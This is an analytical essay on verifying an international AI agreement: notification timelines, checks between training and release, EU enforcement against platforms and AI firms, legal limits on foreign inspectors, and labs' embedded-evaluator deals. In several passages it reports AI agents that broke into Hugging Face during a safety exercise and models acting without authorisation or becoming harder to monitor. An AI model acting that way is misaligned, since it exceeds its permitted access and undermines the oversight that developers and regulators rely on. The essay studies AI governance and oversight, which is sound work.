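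The Chemical Weapons Convention provides some precedent. A state that has converted a former weapons plant to civilian use must give inspectors access to it at any time for ten years. If the state and the OPCW cannot agree on how to verify the conversion, inspectors stay on site and instruments monitor the work continuously. An AI agreement could adopt a similar default, with inspectors stationed at a data centre if the government kept missing deadlines. This would give governments a reason to act faster and put dishonest ones under closer watch.

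The main requirement is staff. Keeping one inspector on site around the clock takes about five inspectors, so 30 sites would need 150, plus analysts at headquarters. The government must also consent to the arrangement at the start and continue to tolerate it afterward.

**Continuous monitoring.** Sealed devices that report chip use every hour are still mostly experimental, but they would show computation accumulating even if no one had filed a notification. In the example, the inspectorate could set an alert at a tenth of the threshold, which the run would reach on 4 January. Monitoring would shorten the first step and replace some of the questions, but someone would still have to find out what the chips were doing, and the rest of the sequence would stay the same.

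If states could agree on only one of these, it should probably be advance notice, because it still works when faster chips let training runs finish before every other part of the procedure can be completed. Simultaneous copies are the easiest to add. Neither requires governments to give up their role as intermediaries, so slowness is a weaker argument against state routing than it first appears, provided that the agreement abandons annual reporting for large runs. The argument is stronger where governments delay on purpose, since they can hold up a visa or an answer however early the notice arrives.

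### Checking a model after training

Inspectors who miss a training run can sometimes still prevent harm, because a finished model stays on the developer's computers until the developer releases it. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. Inspectors could use that time to test what the model can do and to check whether the firm completed the tests the agreement requires. If the rule applies to release rather than training, a state-routed check that takes 26 days may be fast enough.

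OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, and began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days later. In between, it ran more evaluations, concluded that the model had reached the critical level, and strengthened its safeguards. A check by the slower route that started on the day of the announcement would have finished one day before the release began. The interval was partly OpenAI's choice. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay. A firm in a hurry would leave less time for a check, unless the agreement set a minimum period between notifying the inspectorate of a finished model and releasing it.

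A minimum period would favour the state-routed path, because it would leave time for the 11 days that an honest government adds. Thirty days would cover the whole procedure in the example, with four days to spare. The wait would put firms at a disadvantage, possibly a large one, in a market where competitors release new models every few weeks. Firms would also face pressure to treat each update as a minor change to an approved model. A rule that exempted small amounts of extra computation would miss changes that matter. The Olmo team's extra 21 days of reinforcement learning, for example, produced a noticeably better model using about an eighth of the chip time of its initial pre-training.

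Late checks also cannot prevent harm that happens before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a safety exercise. OpenAI now says that models with Astra's abilities need stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, partly because a model could act without authorisation inside the company's own systems. After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for work that involved executing code or using tools that could reach the internet. An inspectorate that arrived between training and release would have been too late to prevent that kind of accident. Someone might also steal the model before the inspectors arrived.

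A check after a training run can also deter violations by making punishment possible. A firm that expects inspectors to reconstruct January's training from its records in March has a reason to follow the rules in January, provided that the records survive and violations are penalized. This works better for firms that plan to keep training models in the same country than for a firm that needs to break the rules only once.

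An AI agreement could set different deadlines for different stages of training, as the IAEA does for different materials. A main run above the threshold would need a check before it started, and later training of a registered model would need one before the firm released the model or gave it access to outside systems. Annual reports might be enough for small runs, if the inspectorate could use them to work out whether several runs belonged to one large model. The hardest case is a firm that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use. Because there is no release date, the inspectorate would need to tie the deadline to the firm's first use of the model.

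## What the Commission's direct powers have obtained from platforms and AI firms

An inspectorate can set deadlines, but it depends on firms to answer truthfully. The European Commission offers the best evidence on whether they do. It has supervised the largest online platforms since 2023 and gained enforcement powers over AI developers on 2 August 2026. The platform cases are old enough to have outcomes, but the AI cases have barely started.

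### Six platform cases from start to finish

*Soziale Medien*, an article on the German regional newspaper site inSüdthüringen, counted more than a dozen proceedings under the Digital Services Act by early December 2026. The Commission had issued preliminary findings 20 times, each time telling a company in writing which rules it thought the company had broken. It had fined three companies. The table shows six cases, or parts of cases, that have reached a result.

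| Company and subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Result | Months to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: paid "verified" badges, advertising records, researchers' data | December 2023 | July 2024 | Fine of €120 million, December 2025 | 24 |
| TikTok: advertising records | February 2024 | May 2025 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | 22 |
| AliExpress: illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | Fine of €550 million, July 2026 | 28 |
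| TikTok Lite: rewards for watching videos | April 2024 | None | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 4 |
| Meta: reporting illegal content and appealing against decisions | April 2024 | October 2025 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 |
| Temu: assessing the risk of illegal products | October 2024 | July 2025 | Fine of €200 million, May 2026 | 19 |

Apart from TikTok Lite, the cases took between one and a half and two and a half years. About half of that time came after the Commission had told the company what it thought was wrong. The company can then read the file and reply, and the Commission has to prepare for a court challenge, such as the one X brought against its fine at the EU's General Court. The Commission answers critics who call it hesitant by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines.

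The Commission resolved the TikTok Lite case quickly because the question was simple. The app rewarded users with vouchers for watching videos, and the law required TikTok to assess the risks before launching such a feature. In April 2024 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

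That is very close to the rule that Corvane broke by starting its run before finishing a required test. The only question was whether the document existed before the launch, while the slower cases mostly required judgements, such as whether Temu had done enough to keep dangerous toys off its site. An AI agreement would probably be much faster to enforce if it mainly required firms to file or finish things before a run starts, and if someone could halt the run when they hadn't.

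The case against X moved more slowly. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €45 million for selling blue badges without checking who the buyers were, €35 million for keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements, and €40 million for obstructing researchers. It left open the harder parts of the case, on illegal content and disinformation. In January 2026 it began a new investigation of X over Grok, the AI chatbot built into the platform, after users had made sexualised images of real people with it.

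The Commission often gets a result in one part of a case while the rest continues. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) says the May fine punished Temu for assessing its risks badly, and that in November the Commission issued further preliminary findings about the measures Temu took against those risks. In between, Temu submitted a plan of five measures, which the Commission accepted on 26 October, giving the company four months to produce an interim assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Business AM's *EU warns Temu of hefty fine as banned products keep appearing* notes that investigators are still looking at Temu's recommendation algorithms and possibly addictive design, two years after the case opened.

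Meta avoided a fine on one point by promising changes. Its users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content, and Meta has agreed to cut this to two. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the commitments became legally binding on 30 November 2026 and that Meta has four months to carry them out, a deadline that falls almost three years after the Commission opened the case. The agreement covers only part of the case. Days later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements.

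Fines have been small compared with the legal maximum. DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* put Meta's maximum possible fine at over €12 billion. The three fines so far total €870 million, less than the €890 million the Commission imposed on Google alone in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act. The largest of the three was against AliExpress, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods (Stan 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

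### What investigators saw inside the companies

The Commission seems to have obtained a good deal of information, which matters more to an inspectorate than the fines. According to Lewis Silkin's summary of the November findings, Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, often doesn't check the reports it receives, and has not hired human moderators in step with the growth in listings. A shopper could not discover most of that from the website, so the Commission must have learned it largely from Temu's own records or staff.

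The Commission obtained some evidence without depending on the company. During the Temu investigation, it relied on a mystery shopping exercise in which testers bought products and checked whether they were legal. Outsiders could do this because the platform is open to the public. An AI inspectorate could similarly test a model that anyone can use, but the public has no access to a training run, so inspectors would rely more heavily on the developer's records.

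The Commission has also ordered companies to keep documents. In January 2025 it told X to preserve internal records about changes to its recommendation system until the end of the year, hand over documents about how the system worked, and give investigators access to some of its technical interfaces. A year later it told X to keep documents about Grok. Such orders take effect without an inspection of the firm's premises, but they still depend on its honesty.

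These powers have not produced quick conclusions. The Commission has yet to fine X over its recommendation system, almost two years after it asked for the documents. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a blog post by Sarah K (2026) for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, presents 2026 as the year when the EU began testing the risk assessments that large companies had been writing since 2023.

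### Researchers who had a right to data

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to let qualified researchers study publicly available data, such as posts and the number of people who saw them. The researchers can't fine platforms, so their experience shows how well a right of access works when someone else has to enforce it.

X's terms of service banned researchers from collecting public data automatically, and its application process for data access discouraged some of them. The Commission objected in July 2024 and fined the company in December 2025. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also put researchers through burdensome procedures, which often left them with partial or unreliable data. By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined either company for this.

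Some researchers have gone to court instead. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group, data on the German election campaign. X contested the order, and the dispute was still unresolved when Germany voted.

Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that platforms do not publish. Although lawmakers built the system to bypass national authorities, they let the regulator in the country where a platform has its European base decide which researchers qualify. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's regulator.

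If an agreement relied on outside experts to test models, they would face the same difficulty at AI firms. A developer that didn't want testers could offer them an old version of a model, a few days of testing or a slow interface, and say that it had given access. The Commission seems aware of this, since one of its first questions to developers was about the access they allow outside evaluators.

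### The first questions to AI developers

Accounts differ on the date of the Commission's first requests under the AI Act. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers took effect. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's lawyers give 29 August.

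The earlier date is almost certainly right. Virkkunen discussed the requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported that the Commission had used its powers that week. The 29th was a Saturday, and Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that she posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which probably explains the later date. The Commission gave journalists more detail on Tuesday 1 September.

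There were two sets of questions, and much of the press coverage ran them together. For example, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, wrote that more than 30 firms in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety and about how they trained their models. Arab48 likewise described more than 30 firms, some of them Chinese, answering questions about safety. Virkkunen's own account to Euractiv separates them:

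- **Safety and security.** Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how they respond to safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release.
- **Copyright and training data.** More than 30 firms had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law. These were firms that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had ignored informal questions about copyright.

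The Commission sent the safety requests to fewer companies than the headlines suggested. Virkkunen said some advanced developers received none because the Commission had already been in close touch with them in recent months.

The copyright list is evidence about voluntary compliance. The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year the Commission relied on informal contact, which Mätzler describes as very cooperative, but more than 30 firms still had not done what the law required or the Commission asked.

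The first letters were also milder than they could have been. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. Mondaq's lawyers read the Act more strictly and think a model provider could be fined for ignoring any request. The difference has not mattered yet, because the companies replied. The Commission was reviewing their answers by 11 October, within seven weeks of asking, and was still analysing them a month later.

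### What the Commission knew about the escaped agents

The requests followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had given the Commission documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission declined for weeks to name the recipients, but dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic on 9 October.

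On Friday 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, as Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon the following week. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes her as saying that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

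Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published in early December, dates the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen gives a different date, but both could be right, since KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says that each company received two requests. Virkkunen's date is better for the detailed questions because she is the official responsible for them.

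She also told the reporters that the Commission had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the AI Act requires, but the reports did not give an overall picture, partly because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained in the summer that the EU found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

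If Virkkunen is right, some of this ignorance would remain whether a supervisor dealt with firms directly or through national governments, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The organisations that were attacked may know more, so an AI inspectorate would need a reporting channel for victims as well as one for developers.

The timing is less excusable. The Commission sent its detailed questions almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face and 96 days after its powers took effect, nearly the length of Corvane's whole training run. KultureGeek, a French technology site and not a strong source, dates the replies to 24 November, 18 days after the questions. The earlier timetable for Corvane allowed two days for a direct question and its answer. If that step took 18 days, even the direct route would take 31 days and produce a finding on 2 February, eight days after the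 run had crossed the agreement's threshold. A question about the number of chips at one site should be much easier to answer than a history of every incident, so 18 days is probably too long an estimate, though two days may be too short.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January at the latest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

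Any case over the escapes would have to deal with the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think the exemption covers the escapes because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk, since the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from use. No court has considered either reading. An international agreement on training runs would need to avoid this doubt, because nearly everything it regulated would happen before release.

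### Getting hold of the models

In May 2026 the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill both for written answers and for the chance to try out their models. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, but iTnews reported that the talks had not yet covered access. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said an offer like OpenAI's would be an ideal outcome of the Anthropic talks too. He avoided a reporter's question about whether the Commission had asked for access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although it had no legal power over Anthropic.

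The pressure on Anthropic was mostly political. In May, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, be given access to the new generation of models. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos. Negotiations over the type and scope of access took months, and White House restrictions on foreign users complicated them further, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité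 européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. ENISA did not get Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1.

Since May, the Commission had gained the power to demand access to a model under the AI Act, and it had said that it would do so if necessary. The only evidence that the law led to ENISA's success is the timing. Anthropic had agreed in principle before the powers took effect, and the Commission thanked it for "constructive engagement". Clubic notes that the Commission did not say whether political pressure had made the difference. ENISA's task also differs from the AI Office's. ENISA tests what a model could do to European computer systems, while the AI Office has to decide whether the model's developer has obeyed the law.

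The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself instead of relying on developers' statements, according to the German trade site etailment, which cites the technology publisher Heise. The Commission says it is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this but has not said which models it will test or when. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support evaluations, and it can draw on a panel of 60 outside scientists.

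In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories say they want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing use and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Test environments would help much more with checking test results than computing use, because a finished model does not record how many chips trained it.

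### What slowed the Commission down

Some of the delay comes from law that an inspectorate would probably want to copy, because a company facing a fine of several percent of its worldwide turnover should be able to see the evidence and answer it. Other legal limits look more like policy choices. The EU gave AI developers a year before their duties could be enforced, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If an international agreement gave existing models a similar two years, most of the models it was meant to control would be obsolete before anyone could check them.

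The pace of the Commission's platform cases only loosely fits the usual suspicion that staff shortages cause delays. The Commission reached preliminary findings against X in seven months, and for the first two of those it had no other open case. The TikTok, AliExpress and Meta cases, opened over the next few months, took 15 to 18 months, which suggests an overloaded team. But the Temu case, opened last of the six, took nine. The subject may matter as much as the workload, since investigators could see X's badges and buy Temu's toys without the companies' help.

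National offices were slower to start. Under the AI Act, each EU country has to name a single point of contact for the authorities that supervise AI products. Only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in the Yicai article. The AI Office sent its first formal requests 22 days after gaining the power to do so. This comparison of the two routes is fairer than most because the same law created both, although setting up a new national office takes more work than sending a request.

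A lack of technical means constrained the Commission much more clearly with AI than with platforms. When its powers over AI began, the Commission had no facility of its own for examining an advanced model, so it could not have checked whether a developer's answers were correct. Its spokesman's statement in early December suggests that it had gone no further than written questions with OpenAI and Anthropic by then. It had not used against either company the strongest powers in the AI Act, such as ordering access to a model's weights or taking the model off the market.

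The Commission has been able to fine and question companies based outside the EU. All three platforms fined so far belong to non-EU groups, and the two Chinese-owned shopping sites account for €750 million of the €870 million in fines. Chinese AI developers also answered the August requests. These companies all want European customers, and the Commission can exchange documents with them without a government's help.

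Location mattered most when the Commission wanted access to the model itself. Temu could hand over its own records, but the White House had a say in who could use Mythos. If Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 in Europe, the AI Act would let the Commission order access to it and fine the company for refusing, but neither the order nor the fine would lift an American export restriction.

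## Whether an international body can compel a firm without its government

Export restrictions are only one way in which a home state can stop a foreign regulator. Supporters of state-routed verification can make a broader argument about sovereignty:

1. Treaties bind the states that join them, so an AI agreement would not by itself give companies any duties.
2. Only the state may use force on its territory, so no international official can make a company there open its doors.
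3. An inspectorate that wants to enter a firm therefore needs either that state's law or the firm's consent.

Treaties normally bind firms only through their governments, but states have made exceptions for the EU and the International Seabed Authority. The US Constitution makes treaties part of American law, but in Medellín v. Texas (2008) the Supreme Court held that courts can enforce a treaty directly only if its makers intended them to. The Senate often rules out direct enforcement when it approves a treaty.

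The claim about force is much harder to dispute. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless international law permits it. The UN Security Council can give such permission, and it gave inspectors sweeping rights in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Even so, Iraqi officials held one team in a Baghdad car park for four days for refusing to return documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council decision against it.

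The conclusion about entry follows, but an outside body can sometimes get a firm's records without entering a building, by threatening to shut the firm out of a market. Even a firm's consent may not be enough, because its government can forbid it to cooperate.

### How American law lets chemical inspectors in

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* allows OPCW inspectors into American plants, but with many conditions. The State Department, which is the US national authority, must authorise every inspection. It must also send the plant written notice, normally within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. An FBI agent accompanies every team, but staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not join, presumably so that companies need not fear a pollution case.

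The government must ask the plant's owner for consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. A routine inspection needs an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the plant must report under the Act, that the OPCW chose it by the treaty's procedures, and that the visit is within the annual limits.

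A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show probable cause, meaning evidence that makes it reasonable to believe that someone has broken the Act. This is a high standard for an inspection that states created to check suspicions. A foreign government might have only a satellite photograph and a few purchase records, and the American officials who would have to argue for the warrant might not want to win.

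These rules come from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. The Court has allowed some warrantless inspections in closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing. AI development is not one of these trades today, though years of detailed regulation might make it one.

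If Corvane were American and refused consent, inspectors could probably get an administrative warrant to count the chips at its declared site. The earlier timetable for the direct route had only eight days to spare, so a warrant that took a week would use up nearly all of them. Searching a hidden data centre would require probable cause.

Anyone who wilfully refuses entry for an authorised inspection breaks the law. The Act set the civil penalty at up to $25,000 a day, so keeping inspectors out for its whole 100-day run would cost Corvane at most $2.5 million, which is trivial for a large developer. A court order to admit the inspectors, or a possible year in prison for a knowing violation, would worry its managers more.

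Two other provisions would cause trouble if Congress copied them into an AI law. One bars inspectors from examining a company's research data unless the Convention requires it, and the records of an AI training run are research data. The other bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. The AI equivalent of a sample would be the snapshots and code that inspectors need to repeat part of a training run, so they would have to repeat it at a facility in the United States, which other states might not trust.

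The most serious provision lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility if he decides it may threaten national security interests. U.S. law otherwise bans refusing entry to inspectors. The treaty contains no national security exception, so a president who used this power could put the United States in breach. No president is known to have used it, and chemical inspectors visit American plants regularly. But the U.S. government already treats the most capable AI models as a matter of national security, so a similar exception for AI could cover nearly every site that mattered.

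### Whether foreign inspectors may search an American firm

Some lawyers doubt that even Congress can give international officials the power to compel a firm. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, sometimes with the Senate's approval, to appoint the officers who exercise significant federal authority. The law professor John Yoo argued that inspectors who search private property under the chemical weapons treaty exercise such authority, although no American official has appointed them and they answer to an organisation in The Hague. The Federalist Society, a conservative lawyers' group, lists his testimony under the title "The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional".

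*The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (Yoo, 1998) starts from the principle that the government cannot escape the Constitution by acting through a treaty. It also quotes a scholar's remark that the Supreme Court has never held a treaty provision unconstitutional.

Defenders of the inspections can reply that OPCW inspectors only observe, ask questions and report. They cannot force entry, arrest anyone or issue orders. American officials authorise each visit and obtain any warrant. The Supreme Court has also held that an officer is someone with a continuing position, so a foreign inspector on a four-day visit is unlikely to qualify.

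This reply seems strong for inspectors who work as the OPCW's do, but it is weaker for the direct path described earlier, in which the inspectorate itself ordered Corvane to stop its run. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to treat later decisions by the members of an ozone treaty as law that American courts could enforce, partly because doing so would raise constitutional problems. An AI inspectorate could avoid most of this difficulty by sending its finding to an American official, who would issue the order. The home state would then control sanctions, but not necessarily the firm's reports or the inspectors' questions.

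### China's rule on sending data to foreign authorities

Chinese law creates a different obstacle, even for firms that want to cooperate. Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. According to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), this includes multinational companies operating in China. Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the law does not identify the authority that gives approval.

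An earlier draft of Article 36 applied only when a foreign body had asked for the data. The final version dropped that condition, so a company also needs approval to volunteer information, according to the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021). Companies that break the rule face fines of at least 100,000 yuan, and in serious cases up to 5 million yuan and the loss of their business licence. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for practising lawyers, classes Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from obeying foreign authorities.

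It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a foreign law enforcement body, especially if China were a member. A cautious company would probably assume that it did. If Corvane were Chinese, it could be fined because an engineer emailed the inspectorate about the 10,000 extra chips using records on a server in Hangzhou, even if the answer was truthful and harmless.

The same article leaves room for approval in advance. Under the Cyber Policy Portal's translation, Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data in accordance with the relevant laws and treaties. An AI agreement could state that China, by joining, approved the release of every record the agreement covered. Chinese firms could then answer inspectors directly without seeking permission each time. Without such a clause, officials could reconsider whether to approve a request whenever the answer would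 be embarrassing.

### How American inspectors reached Chinese audit firms

The United States has already used access to its stock exchanges to open the files of Chinese audit firms to its inspectors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator that Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. For almost 20 years China did not let it fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets.

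In December 2020 Congress passed a law banning trade in a company's shares if the Board had been unable to inspect its auditor for three years running. A year later the Board formally declared that it could not inspect in mainland China or Hong Kong, which put well over 100 Chinese companies at risk of losing their American listings.

On 26 August 2022, 20 months after the law passed, the Board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The Board said the agreement let it inspect any audit firm and any audit it chose, see complete, unredacted working papers, and interview everyone involved. More than 30 of its staff then spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December 2022 the Board announced that it had received complete access.

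The inspection reports, published in May 2023, showed that auditors had signed their opinions without enough evidence in seven of the eight audits, including all four by KPMG. Later that year the Board fined two PwC firms a total of $7 million after finding that staff had widely shared answers to training tests. The Board has no police in China, but its access was enough to uncover serious problems at the firms.

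However, the threat led the Chinese government to let the firms cooperate. The audit firms could not have satisfied the Board on their own, because Chinese securities law also barred them from handing over such papers without consent. Chinese regulators described the agreement differently from the Board, stressing that the Board would obtain the papers through them and that they would take part in the interviews. The arrangement lasts only as long as China keeps to it and the United States is willing to carry out the threat.

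A firm can also leave the market. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange.

### American pressure on EU enforcement

The United States has objected strongly when others use access to their markets as leverage over American companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign fines and digital rules he considered unfair to American firms. In August he threatened further tariffs, and limits on exports of American chips, against countries with such rules. That month the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned leading technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy a foreign government might be illegal. The companies could therefore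 face legal action at home for obeying European regulators.

After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US trade office named European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred five Europeans from entering the United States, among them Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

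Despite American threats, the Commission fined Google in July 2026 and has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether the pressure made some decisions slower or milder, because the Commission doesn't announce the cases it decides not to open. So far, a bloc of 27 countries with hundreds of millions of customers has been able to withstand the threats.

An inspectorate would be more vulnerable to US pressure, because Washington could give each member state a reason to keep its market open to American firms. A threat to close the EU market to a Chinese developer might still help persuade Beijing to negotiate.

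### What the AI firms have agreed to

Firms can also invite outsiders in, and two have promised to. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to bringing independent evaluators into its offices. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reported that the evaluators would have desks, badges and access to training and safety procedures, and could publish their main findings without Anthropic's editing. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Ough mentions the discouraging precedent of Superalignment, a safety unit that OpenAI announced in 2023 and dissolved within a year.

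At the end of September, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says that the steps are voluntary and that evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess.

The details had to be negotiated. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. On 22 September OpenAI published its own principles for assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these included time to fix problems before publication.

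Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks had moved on by 8 October.

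A week later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four partners, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls "pilot embedded assessors". The terms vary a good deal.

| Company and evaluator | Scale | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six METR staff with offices, company computers and access similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
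| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months | OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to; they may publish what staff tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it themselves |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
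| OpenAI and Goodfire | Researchers who study the inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, which adds that METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Most of the OpenAI terms come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi, who welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge. An inspectorate's main job would be to check compliance, but he noted that none of the assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

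NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI also often approves the individual evaluators, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing the company. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access after Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as support for its commitments under the White House document, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

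Voluntary access has still produced substantial information. On 5 November METR published a study based on about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was calling for a slower pace, and it appeared shortly before the company's planned stock market listing. By then, METR had probably learned more about Anthropic's research than the European Commission had from written questions.

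According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said METR's study was separate from the new embedded evaluators. The study therefore shows what Anthropic was willing to share before that programme had produced anything.

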